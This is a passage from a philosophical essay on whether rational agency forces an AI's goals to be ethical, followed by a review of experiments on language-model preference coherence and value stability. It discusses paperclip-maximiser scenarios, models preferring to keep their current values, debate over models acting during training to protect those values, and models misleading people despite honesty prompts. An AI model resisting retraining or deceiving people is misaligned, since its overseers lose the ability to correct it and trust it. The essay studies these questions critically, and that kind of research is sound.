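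4. Thinking and acting take time, and the agent relies on its later self to finish what it starts. So it must want not to interfere with its later self's capacities, and to help make sure that its later self has them.
5. Its later self has no special status among agents, so it must want the same for all of them.
6. We have reason to do what our ideal counterparts would want us to do. So everyone has reason not to interfere with other agents' capacities, and to help sustain them.

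The third step explains why the new desire has to be final. If the agent protected its records only as a means to its other ends, it would stop protecting them as soon as it wanted a comforting belief more than anything else. Still, an agent that tampers with its records does satisfy its strongest desire, which is half of what we said agents do well. We need a reason to say that it should have prioritized the other half.

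The argument depends on the fifth step, because without it the argument supports only a kind of prudence. Suppose the scheduling agent makes 200 bookings on Monday and leaves another 100 for Tuesday. If something scrambles its memory overnight, it may have wasted Monday's work, so it has a reason to protect its later self. It doesn't rely in this way on a rival office's scheduling agent, and if the two compete for rooms, it does better when the rival fails. The rival might be able to harm it, which gives it a reason to want the rival not to interfere with it, but that is different from wanting not to interfere with the rival.

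Hortense's case casts doubt even on the fourth step. On Monday she relies on her Tuesday self to go through with the operation, but her Tuesday self wants something different, so she has a reason to hire thugs. An agent wants its later self to be capable mainly because it expects that self to share its goals.

Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, argues that Smith makes two assumptions without defending them: that an ideal agent has what it takes to stay ideal, as far as this is under its control, and, roughly, that it treats its own capacities and everyone else's alike. He thinks this makes the argument circular. Someone who doubted that good agents care about others would hardly grant that they treat everyone's capacities alike. Bukoski also objects that Smith's theory of reasons, in step 6, can't give the new desires any authority. It is plausible that we should do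 what we would want if we were better informed and more consistent, because those wants would develop from the ones we have. This is much less plausible if our ideal counterpart gets some of its desires from a theory of agency.

Lindeman replies in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* that Smith can answer both objections, and that critics have missed strengths in his kind of explanation. Enoch argues in *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails* that Smith's theory is similar enough to earlier ones that the shmagency objection applies to it too, so we can still ask why anyone should care about being a good agent.

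Smith's recent work contains a possible answer to Enoch. Someone who wonders what she can know by reflection alone wants to find out, and believes that thinking about the question will help. She is therefore already an agent, and she can discover this just by thinking. Smith concludes that agency belongs to the basic structure of the world, and is not just one kind of thing that we happen to have a word for. But she could reason this way without relying on anyone else, so the argument doesn't help with the step from her later self to other people.

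### Learning what counts as a paperclip

Petersen starts from the practical difficulty that designers can't write down a complicated goal in full. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy they would snap at once. Nor does it settle whether good clips count if nobody could ever use them because the machine has turned all the people and paper into more clips. A machine with this goal would have to work out the answers for itself.

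It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. If a machine revises its goal by some standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal all along, and if it has no standard, the revision is arbitrary. Petersen proposes overall coherence as the standard, because it can guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a coherent goal can't both require and forbid tiny paperclips, and it shouldn't call for paperclips made of a material the machine believes doesn't exist.

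Suppose the machine has to decide whether a paperclip must be able to hold paper, and whether staples, clips too flimsy to hold paper, and 20-nanometre clips count as paperclips. These four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers. If a paperclip must hold paper, the flimsy and 20-nanometre clips can't count, so six of the sets contradict themselves. The machine can adopt any of the other ten without contradiction. One of these allows only useful clips, and another would let the machine cover the planet with 20-nanometre clips.

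To get from coherence to ethics, Petersen argues that a coherent agent must be able to cooperate with its future selves, which Hortense can't do. Software can copy itself, split and merge, so often no sharp line will separate an agent's future self from a distinct descendant. Petersen therefore treats both as part of one "teleological thread", Bostrom's phrase for a series of agents that share their goals. Petersen adds that the thread also runs backwards, to the machine's designers, who aimed it at their goals just as it aims its successors at its own. The machine should therefore consider why they wanted paperclips. If its designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on a former boss at an office supply store, the machine will notice that her goals also came from somewhere, and that no sharp line separates them from other people's. It then has to reconcile everyone's goals, and Petersen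 thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

The argument is weak where it moves backward, from an agent's successors to its predecessors. An agent shapes its successors because doing so serves its current goal, and that gives it no reason to serve whoever shaped it. Someone can understand why her parents wanted her to be a dentist without wanting to be one. The lack of a sharp line between an agent and whoever shaped it does little to help the argument, because two things can be distinct without a sharp line between them, as red and orange are.

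Even a machine that took everyone's goals into account could work against them. A Caligula who wanted to frustrate as many of other people's goals as possible would have to study those goals carefully. Multiplying every weight that an ethical machine gives to other people's goals by −1 produces a machine that is just as coherent and reasons over the same information.

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises a further problem for machines that adjust their goals and beliefs to fit each other. People sometimes decide that they never wanted the grapes they can't reach, which he calls "thinkful wishing". A machine that has made three paperclips could likewise conclude that it only ever wanted three. Designers could prevent this by giving the machine a fixed target that it has to learn about, such as satisfying whatever wishes someone has written down and sealed in an envelope.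 But Bostrom, who came up with the envelope example, accepts that such a machine never changes its final goal and only learns what the goal involves. If the machine ends up caring about people, that is because of the target its designers chose.

Petersen accepts that his argument fails for goals simple enough to specify exactly, which might include making clips of a given alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. An estimate that low doesn't require much doubt about any one step, since six independent claims that are each 82% likely have only about a 30% chance of all being true. By 2020 he was calling the comfort his argument offered "pretty cold".

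### Agents among other agents

Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* starts from people's ability to step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them. They answer by relying on a "practical identity", a description under which they value themselves, such as being a parent or a teacher. A person can give up any particular practical identity, but she needs at least one, because without one she would have no reasons to act. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values a practical identity is committed to valuing her own humanity, meaning her nature as a being who needs reasons, and therefore to valuing humanity in others.

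Caligula might accept her argument up to the last sentence. He could value his own power to choose his ends and place no value on other people's. Korsgaard agrees that if reasons were private, consistency would not force anyone to take other people's reasons into account. She therefore argues that reasons are public by nature, so that we can't treat our own as reasons while hearing everyone else's as mere noise. Her conclusion about other people depends on this claim. Even if she is right, an agent could deny the claim without being inconsistent in the way that cyclic preferences are.

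Many philosophers have concluded that an account of agency thin enough for everyone to accept can't yield anything as substantial as morality. Samuel thinks this misunderstands Korsgaard's aim. On this reading, she wanted to explain why moral facts matter to us at all, rather than derive morality from premises that nobody could dispute. Facts about numbers, by contrast, can leave us indifferent. Her answer is that moral facts come from our own agency, which could be true even if the correct account of agency were rich and controversial.

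Samuel raises a different objection to Korsgaard's account. Suppose someone promises herself to smile at strangers more often. If she scowls at a passer-by, she breaks a promise about him but not one she made to him, so she hasn't wronged him. Samuel worries that on Korsgaard's theory all our duties are ultimately like this, because each of us would respect others as part of keeping herself unified as an agent. A similar worry applies to Smith, whose ideal agent starts caring about others because its own capacities require it.

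Samuel's solution is to treat agency as social from the start, a view that goes back to Fichte and Hegel. People learn to stand back from their desires by dealing with others, each recognising the other as an agent, so nobody can be an agent alone. But Samuel doesn't try to deduce particular duties from this. Just as the capacity for language can develop into English or Mandarin, mutual recognition can develop into many ways of living together, each with its own duties. Someone who wanders into a courtroom and starts describing what she saw is not a witness, because being a witness depends on the judge and the lawyers recognising her as one. Samuel thinks that being a person also depends on a community, though less obviously.

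If agency requires agents to recognise one another, we do get norms that concern other people. But the scheduling agent recognises nobody, and neither would a paperclip machine, however well it planned. On Samuel's account they aren't agents, so the norms of agency don't apply to them, though the paperclip machine would be just as dangerous. The norms also vary between forms of social life, so they don't amount to a final goal that every agent must have. Samuel admits that the account gives someone who finds her own society oppressive no standpoint outside it from which to criticise it as a whole.

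*Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is Aristotelianism in new terminology. Aristotelians traditionally judge a living thing by the standards of its kind, so a wolf that can't hunt with the pack is defective as a wolf. If standards for agents work like this, the standards for a machine depend on what kind of agent it is, and we can't assume that it shares our kind.

### A machine that could think again

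Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the orthogonality thesis without relying on any theory of agency. They argue that people can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to as well. It might then realize that making only paperclips is not worthwhile. If "intelligence" means only skill at achieving given goals, it could accompany almost any goal. But Müller and Cannon think the argument that AI threatens human existence requires a more general kind of intelligence, because only a machine with that kind would escape human control.

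Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an agent can be able to reconsider a goal without having a motive to change it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and know exactly what it morally ought to do. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it won't act on that knowledge, since giving up the goal would usually mean fewer paperclips. This repeats Omohundro's argument, including its assumption that the machine judges a change of goal by the goal it already has.

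People do seem to change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is hard to believe of Scrooge, Petersen's example of someone who comes to value warmth and good cheer above money. We can say that Scrooge always wanted to be happy and found a better way to be happy, but "happy" is so vague that this hardly differs from saying that he learned what to want. Dung's other suggestion, that machines may be different from us, is safer. He is probably right about a machine with one precise goal. A machine with several vague goals could change a great deal by reflecting on them, and might well improve. But the result would depend on the goals it started with, and coherence doesn't ensure that those would include the affections Scrooge had before he changed.

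Another argument would supply the missing motive. Olle Häggström points out that a superintelligence would have to be moral if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, it can know them, and nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being moved to do it. These views are fairly popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics in which 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgements motivate.

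Dung answers that the view that moral judgements always motivate is about what we should call a moral judgement. Suppose a machine tells us that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Philosophers who hold this view would say that the machine wasn't sincere or didn't fully grasp what "wrong" means. They wouldn't say that such a machine is impossible, so, as Dung remarks, their view is not comforting.

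Dung leaves open whether a system can learn to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks only if it has certain goals. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to maximise almost any reward, and game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points in senseless ways, such as moving in circles for ever. But these are narrow skills. If broader capability does require certain goals, that would be a serious problem for the orthogonality thesis, and experiments could in principle reveal it. But it would be a fact about how capable agents come to exist, and a coherent agent with some other goal would not be making a mistake.

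### What the three norms exclude

We can list what coherence, goal preservation and reflective stability rule out, and ask whether each item is a goal or only a combination of attitudes.

| What the norm excludes | What the agent could change instead | Does it exclude a goal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclic preferences over fixed outcomes | Any one of the preferences in the cycle | No |
| A plan that the agent predicts it will abandon | The plan, its later options or its later preferences | No |
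| A goal that calls for its own removal | Nothing, if the agent must keep every goal it has | Yes, on the strict version of goal preservation |

Cyclic preferences are the simplest case. If the scheduling agent has a strict preference between each pair of three weekdays, there are eight possible patterns, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Any single preference, such as Monday over Tuesday, appears in three of the six rankings, so coherence rules out no single preference by itself. As before, this assumes that the outcomes are the days themselves and not the moves between them.

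Hortense and the agent stranded in the desert both have plans that conflict with what they know they will do. The agent would like to promise to pay its driver but knows that it won't pay. Neither is reflectively stable, because each would change their later self if they could. But neither has to give up what they want. Hortense can book an anaesthetic, and the agent can look for a way to bind itself to pay. It wants to reach the city and keep its money, which are both ordinary goals.

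The only real exceptions are goals that call for their own removal, such as the goal of having different contents in one's goal file every Monday. Reversing the preferences matters here because a strict rule against changing goals excludes this goal but allows its opposite, keeping the file exactly as it is. The looser rule of judging every option by one's current goal excludes neither. Similarly, Armstrong's agent that wants to be less efficient can pursue its goal rationally, though it will get worse at doing so.

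Whether an agent breaks the strict rule also depends on how we describe its goal. A machine that makes paperclips until Friday and then switches to thumbtacks may have replaced one goal with another, or it may always have had the single goal of making paperclips until Friday and thumbtacks after that. Only the first breaks the rule, but the machine's output is the same in both cases.

The strict rule excludes these goals only when they concern the agent itself. If the scheduling agent wanted a neighboring machine's file to change every Monday, it could keep that goal indefinitely. Caligula's goal concerns other people's suffering, so he can pursue it for the rest of his life without breaking any of the three norms.

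## Experiments on language models: coherent preferences and stable values

Experiments can show whether capable AI systems satisfy coherence, goal preservation or reflective stability, but not whether those norms bind them. Similarly, counting beginners' illegal moves in chess wouldn't show whether the rules apply to them. The experiments still matter to constitutivism, because a system that pursued its goals well while breaking one of the norms would be a counterexample to the claim that every agent must satisfy it. In experiments so far, large language models have ranked very different outcomes consistently, but similar outcomes less consistently. There is much less evidence on whether models would keep their values if they could change them.

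### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 23 language models. Five were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest were open models from families such as Llama and Qwen. The researchers used 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which event it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because a model's answers can vary, they usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. From the answers, they estimated how likely the model was to choose each outcome.

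They then looked for utilities that would predict these choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some randomness. The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as x's lead grows. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

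Larger models also had fewer preference cycles. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three randomly picked outcomes was below 1%. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time. A model that had a definite ranking of the three outcomes but went against it in 10% of its choices would produce one 9% of the time, so the largest models must have been much more consistent than that. However, three outcomes picked at random from such a varied list are usually easy to rank. Cycles are more likely among outcomes of similar value, which random selection would rarely group together.

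Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models valued gambles consistently with their outcomes, for example by comparing a model's utility for a 50% chance of $100 with the average of its utilities for $100 and nothing. The difference shrank as models grew, including when the model had to infer the probabilities itself. In one such case, they compared its utility for a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 with its utilities for victories by individual candidates. In another test, larger models tended to value intermediate situations according to where they were likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

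These results come from multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to those might have little to do with what it does otherwise. The researchers therefore asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. The utilities are clearly related to the models' other choices, but an agent that always maximised them would score 100%.

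### What a forced choice leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more decisively, and interpret this as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete. But a model that is allowed only two answers can't report that it is unable to compare the options. The scheduling agent that couldn't compare Monday with Thursday would still have to answer "A" or "B". It might always answer "A", answer at random, or always choose Thursday out of habit. In the first two cases, averaging over both orders of the options gives 50% for each day, which looks like indifference. In the third, the agent appears to strictly prefer Thursday.

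The researchers noticed the first of these patterns in real models. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way, because the utilities fit better when the analysis treats such cases as ties. The better fit is good evidence that the letter doesn't reveal a preference for either outcome, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent, because we would expect the same improvement if the model couldn't compare the outcomes. To distinguish indifference from an inability to compare, we could improve one option slightly and see whether the model then chooses it, as in the free lunch example.

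The fitted utilities can conceal a gap of this kind. Suppose the agent always prefers Monday with lunch to Monday without lunch, but chooses Thursday half the time when it is paired with either Monday option. No ordinary utility function fits this pattern, since Thursday would have to be exactly as good as two options that differ in value. But the formula above can come very close. Let the average utilities be 1 for Monday with lunch, 0 for Monday without lunch and 0.5 for Thursday, and let the variances be 0.05 for each Monday option and 100 for Thursday. The formula then predicts that the agent will choose Monday with lunch over Monday without it 99.9% of the time, and both comparisons with Thursday come out at about 52% to 48%. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore looks like one with complete preferences and a highly variable utility for Thursday, so a close fit shows that choices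 are orderly but not that preferences are complete.

Other experimenters use different tests of completeness. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter, and scored them on whether that letter was on the menu. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also let models answer "Indifferent", and checked whether they gave the same answer when the options changed places. The table shows how the scheduling agent would do on each test if it couldn't compare the two days.

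| Study | What counts as completeness | Result for an agent that can't compare Monday with Thursday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choosing the same outcome decisively in both orders | Low if it always answers "A", high if it always says Thursday |
| Buchanan and Foster | Answering with a letter on the menu | A perfect score if it answers "A" or "B" |
| Tak and colleagues | Giving the same answer in both orders | A pass if it says "Indifferent" both times |

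None of these tests separates a gap from indifference, so a high score is weak evidence for the completeness axiom.

A model's answer may also be a guess about what the questioner wants to hear, as an example from Tak and colleagues suggests. They offered Qwen3-4B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, a choice between $20 and $30. The model wrote that as an AI it had no personal preferences and couldn't receive money. Its reasoning went on to consider the answer "Indifferent" and which answer the user expected, and it eventually chose the $30. This interpretation relies on the model's written reasoning, which isn't always a reliable guide to what produced an answer.

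### Seven versions of the same outcome

A harder test is to vary one outcome by degrees. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes Mazeika's team had used and added three worse and three better versions of each, making seven in all. In the scheduling example, this would be like offering the Monday meeting with one of seven lunches, ranked from worst to best. The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If the agent likes better lunches, improving the lunch should never make it less likely to choose Monday over Thursday.

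This gives a curve of seven percentages for each combination of outcome and fixed statement, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls as the outcome improves. On average across 16 versions of the models, 59.5% of curves passed. The best score was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

When the models saw two versions of the same outcome side by side, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so confusion about which was better doesn't explain the failures. Sometimes they preferred the better version in a direct comparison but chose the worse one more often when each was compared with the same third statement. If they usually choose the worse version over the third statement but usually choose the third statement over the better version, their preferences form a cycle. In the same way, the agent might prefer a banquet to sandwiches, Monday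 with sandwiches to Thursday, and Thursday to Monday with a banquet.

The researchers tested six models with reasoning both on and off:

| Model | Curves that passed, reasoning off | Curves that passed, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
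| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, which counts against the idea that coherence simply increases with scale. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers may make small models more coherent by training them on the outputs of larger ones, though they didn't test this. They also ran Llama-3.1-8B, two Mistral models and a version of GLM-4.5 without the usual training as an assistant.

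The test is strict, because a curve fails if it falls even once, such as from 90% to 89%. If falls were independent, a chance of about one in twelve at each of the six steps would produce the average score of 59.5%. The untrained version of GLM-4.5 passed only 10.1% of the time, although most of its curves rose fairly steadily apart from small dips. The models' choices were far from random, since knowing which of the seven versions a model had seen helped predict its choices for about 95% of the outcomes, even in held-out comparisons.

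The test can also be too lenient. A model that always answered "A" would choose every version half the time once the researchers had averaged over both orders, and its flat curves would all pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80.1%, but its curves were unusually flat on average. With reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest figure for any model. Some flat curves are reasonable, since no improvement to lunch should outweigh a human life, but the score doesn't show how often the model was consistent and how often it was merely unresponsive.

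Ajayi and colleagues think their results call earlier claims of coherence into question. The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because the earlier one mostly compares outcomes far apart in value, while theirs looks for reversals among outcomes close together. A model with roughly stable preferences and some noise could do well on the first test and badly on the second. But uniform noise probably doesn't explain all the failures, since models passed least often on outcomes about religion and personal freedom and most often on those about life and species. The researchers attribute this difference to disagreement in the models' training texts. The evidence for the difference is thin, because only one of the 100 outcomes concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom.

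Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are the newest models that any of these researchers tested. (GPT-5.5 was used only to help check the order of the seven versions.) Developers have since released more capable models, and these results don't show whether the newer ones make fewer reversals.

### Testing the axioms separately

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several open models, to choose between portfolios without reasoning first. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. Every model consistently favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts.

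Cycles were rare for most models. The researchers checked sets of three portfolios in which a model's first two choices implied a ranking, to see whether the third choice agreed. It agreed at least 95.7% of the time for eleven of the models, but only 85.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, so about one in seven of that model's sets was a cycle.

The models did much worse when the researchers changed something that shouldn't matter. When the two portfolios were identical, several models almost always chose the same letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no harm, because the model gets the same portfolio either way. But the same habit could be expensive when the portfolios are only very similar. If a model tends to choose the first option, a trader could charge it a small fee for a swap and another to reverse it, each time listing the swap ahead of "keep what you have". The researchers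 didn't test this. They also averaged out the effect of position before looking for cycles, so a model with few cycles might still be vulnerable to such a trader.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also affected the choice between those two. The researchers scored this from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds of choosing one over the other stayed the same. The models' averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean the odds had changed by a factor of about 15, and 0.920 would mean they had changed by about 17%. Economists call the rule against such changes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Breaking this rule is less serious than having a cycle. If the odds in favour of one portfolio rise from 3:1 to 45:1, the model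 has become much more decisive but still favours the same portfolio.

Tak and colleagues tested all four axioms behind expected-utility theory. For continuity, they offered a guaranteed $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched only once between the guaranteed amount and the gamble. For independence, they checked whether a model's preference between two gambles stayed the same when they mixed both with the same third gamble. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, which fits the pattern Ajayi's team found for most models.

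But in the continuity and independence tests, the prompt instructed the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model could pass by following the instruction and doing the arithmetic, even if it had no preferences about money. The tests therefore show whether a model can act like an expected-utility maximiser when someone gives it a goal. That is useful to know about a system that will mostly work on other people's goals, but it doesn't show that the model has coherent preferences of its own. The transitivity tests are better evidence, because some of them specified no goal. For example, the model had to say whether it was morally better to lie, tell the truth or stay silent when only the lie would save someone's life.

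The studies also found different attitudes to risk. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models gave up some expected return to avoid risk, while Qwen3-4B, when it could reason, chose the gamble or the sure amount, whichever was worth more on average. Expected-utility theory allows both attitudes, but Qwen3-4B's treatment of unknown odds is harder to fit into the theory. It strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. If it still preferred the known bet after the unknown bet's winning and losing outcomes were swapped, it would violate Savage's axioms, since an event and its opposite can't both have a probability below half.

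### Would a model keep its values?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models prefer to keep their current values. They took pairs of outcomes that a model ranked differently, described a future in which its preference between them had reversed, and added these descriptions to the questionnaire. Larger models tended to rate the most drastic reversals lower. We would expect this of an agent that judges its future by its present goals, but the researchers say the result doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

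It may not even show that models care about keeping their own values. Suppose a model prefers saving a child's life to receiving $10. A future in which it prefers the $10 sounds bad because indifference to a child's life sounds bad in anyone. We could test this by asking the first model about the same change in another model. If it disliked that change just as much, it would be expressing an opinion about good and bad values, with no special concern for its own.

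The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues asked the same questions in seven languages, with different labels and with typing errors, and placed some of them inside long records of programming work. Emotional prompts had more effect. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act like a frightened person, it refused almost every gamble. This need not mean that its values had changed, since it was following an instruction to play a part. They also altered the model's internal activity directly to induce fear, but the effects were smaller and less reliable. Both methods slightly reduced how often the model satisfied the axioms.

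Training can change a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and one more cautious, and its later choices closely matched both targets. Mazeika's team trained the same model to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. These results fit the view that coherence does not determine an agent's goals, since the same model can acquire different preferences without obviously becoming less coherent.

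Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models have more similar utilities. This could mean that greater capability leads to particular values, but they suspect that the cause is the models' overlapping training data. Their explanation seems likely, given how easily a little more training changes the values, but they didn't compare equally capable models trained on very different data.

Successful training doesn't show whether a model would try to prevent that training. Researchers disagree on whether models act during training in ways that protect their existing values.

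### Models that edit their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models revise their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, try it in test conversations, and then either adopt it and repeat the process or declare that no further change was worthwhile. Most runs allowed up to 20 versions. Each run used one of three instructions, which either assigned no goal, asked the model to make itself happier, or asked it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Each model completed three runs per instruction, for a total of 54 runs.

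The table shows how many runs ended because the model decided to stop, and what share of its drafts it rejected.

| Model | No goal | Become happier | Become better | Drafts rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 15.8% |
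| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3.6% |

Both Claude models stopped every time, usually after only a few versions, while GPT-4o stopped in one run out of nine. Three runs per condition are too few to say much about the models whose stopping rates fell in between. Grok-4's results are also harder to interpret because its three attempts to become better ended when it reached its input length limit.

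Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's runs continue to 101 versions, and the model was still revising the prompt. By then it was mostly replacing words. One revision changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic", kept the prompt's eight sections, and claimed a significant improvement in empathy and ethics. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and lasted through even the longest run. GPT-4o's stated values therefore seem to have persisted even though it never settled on a prompt, which is another reason to treat goal preservation and reflective stability separately.

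When a model stops, it has examined its prompt and chosen to keep it, which is at least something like reflective stability. The Claude models also seem to have examined their prompts more carefully, averaging between 14 and 18 test conversations per version, compared with fewer than three for the two OpenAI models. But every model wrote its own tests and judged its own results, so a decision to stop shows only that the model found nothing it would change. A model with a trained reluctance to alter itself would also stop early. As with the gate that rejects every update, stopping doesn't show that the prompt is good.

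The lasting values are only limited evidence that a model tries to preserve its goals. A model in this experiment could change its prompt but not its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, so the same weights produced every version. If training has made a model inclined to write about honesty, it will probably do so on its hundredth attempt as well as its first, whether or not it cares about remaining honest. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would judge a change of goal by its current goal, as the realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues does.

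The study also shows only what was written in the prompts, not how the models using them behaved, a limitation Stroganov acknowledges for the analysis of lasting values. A model can mislead people even when its prompt describes honesty as important. A stronger experiment would let a model approve or refuse a change to its weights that actually altered its behaviour, and then check how it behaved. The study would also be worth repeating with newer models, since Stroganov's date from 2024 and 2025.

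### Doing useful work with incoherent preferences

People already use models such as Claude Opus 4.6 for programming tasks that would take a person hours. If Opus 4.6 does this work well, and some of the reversals Ajayi's team found are real preference cycles, then it pursues goals capably over a long task while breaking the axioms. A constitutivist about coherence could respond in several ways.

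If a model has cyclic preferences, one response is that it isn't an agent. Someone who thinks agency requires reflection or mutual recognition might say this for independent reasons. But if the cyclic preferences are the only reason, the claim that all agents are coherent becomes true by definition.

A more plausible response is that the cycles belong to no single agent. The researchers combined answers to thousands of separate questions, and a language model can take on many characters. Perhaps each answer comes from a character with coherent preferences, and the cycle appears only when we combine the answers, as it did for Alice, Bob and Carol on the company board. The norm would then still hold, but only for characters that may last no longer than one answer. We could test this by giving a model all three comparisons in one conversation and asking it to trade. The response would gain support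 if the cycles disappeared, but the constitutivist would need another one if they remained.

The constitutivist might also say that coherence matters only among the preferences that guide what an agent is doing. A model fixing a program needs to prefer working code to broken code throughout the task, and it can do this whatever it thinks about religion. This position is close to Korsgaard's instrumental principle, but it gives up full expected-utility coherence as a norm, because the axioms also cover choices that never come up in the agent's work.

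The last option is to accept that Claude Opus 4.6 is an agent and call its cycles a defect. No experiment could refute this, but we would still need a reason to think that a cycle makes the model worse as an agent when it doesn't affect anything the model is trying to do. None of the researchers checked whether models with fewer reversals do better at long tasks. GPT-5.4 Mini had fewer than the full GPT-5.4, so comparing those two would be a natural place to start. If more coherent models did better at long tasks, developers would have a good reason to make their models more coherent, though usefulness alone wouldn't make coherence part of being an agent.
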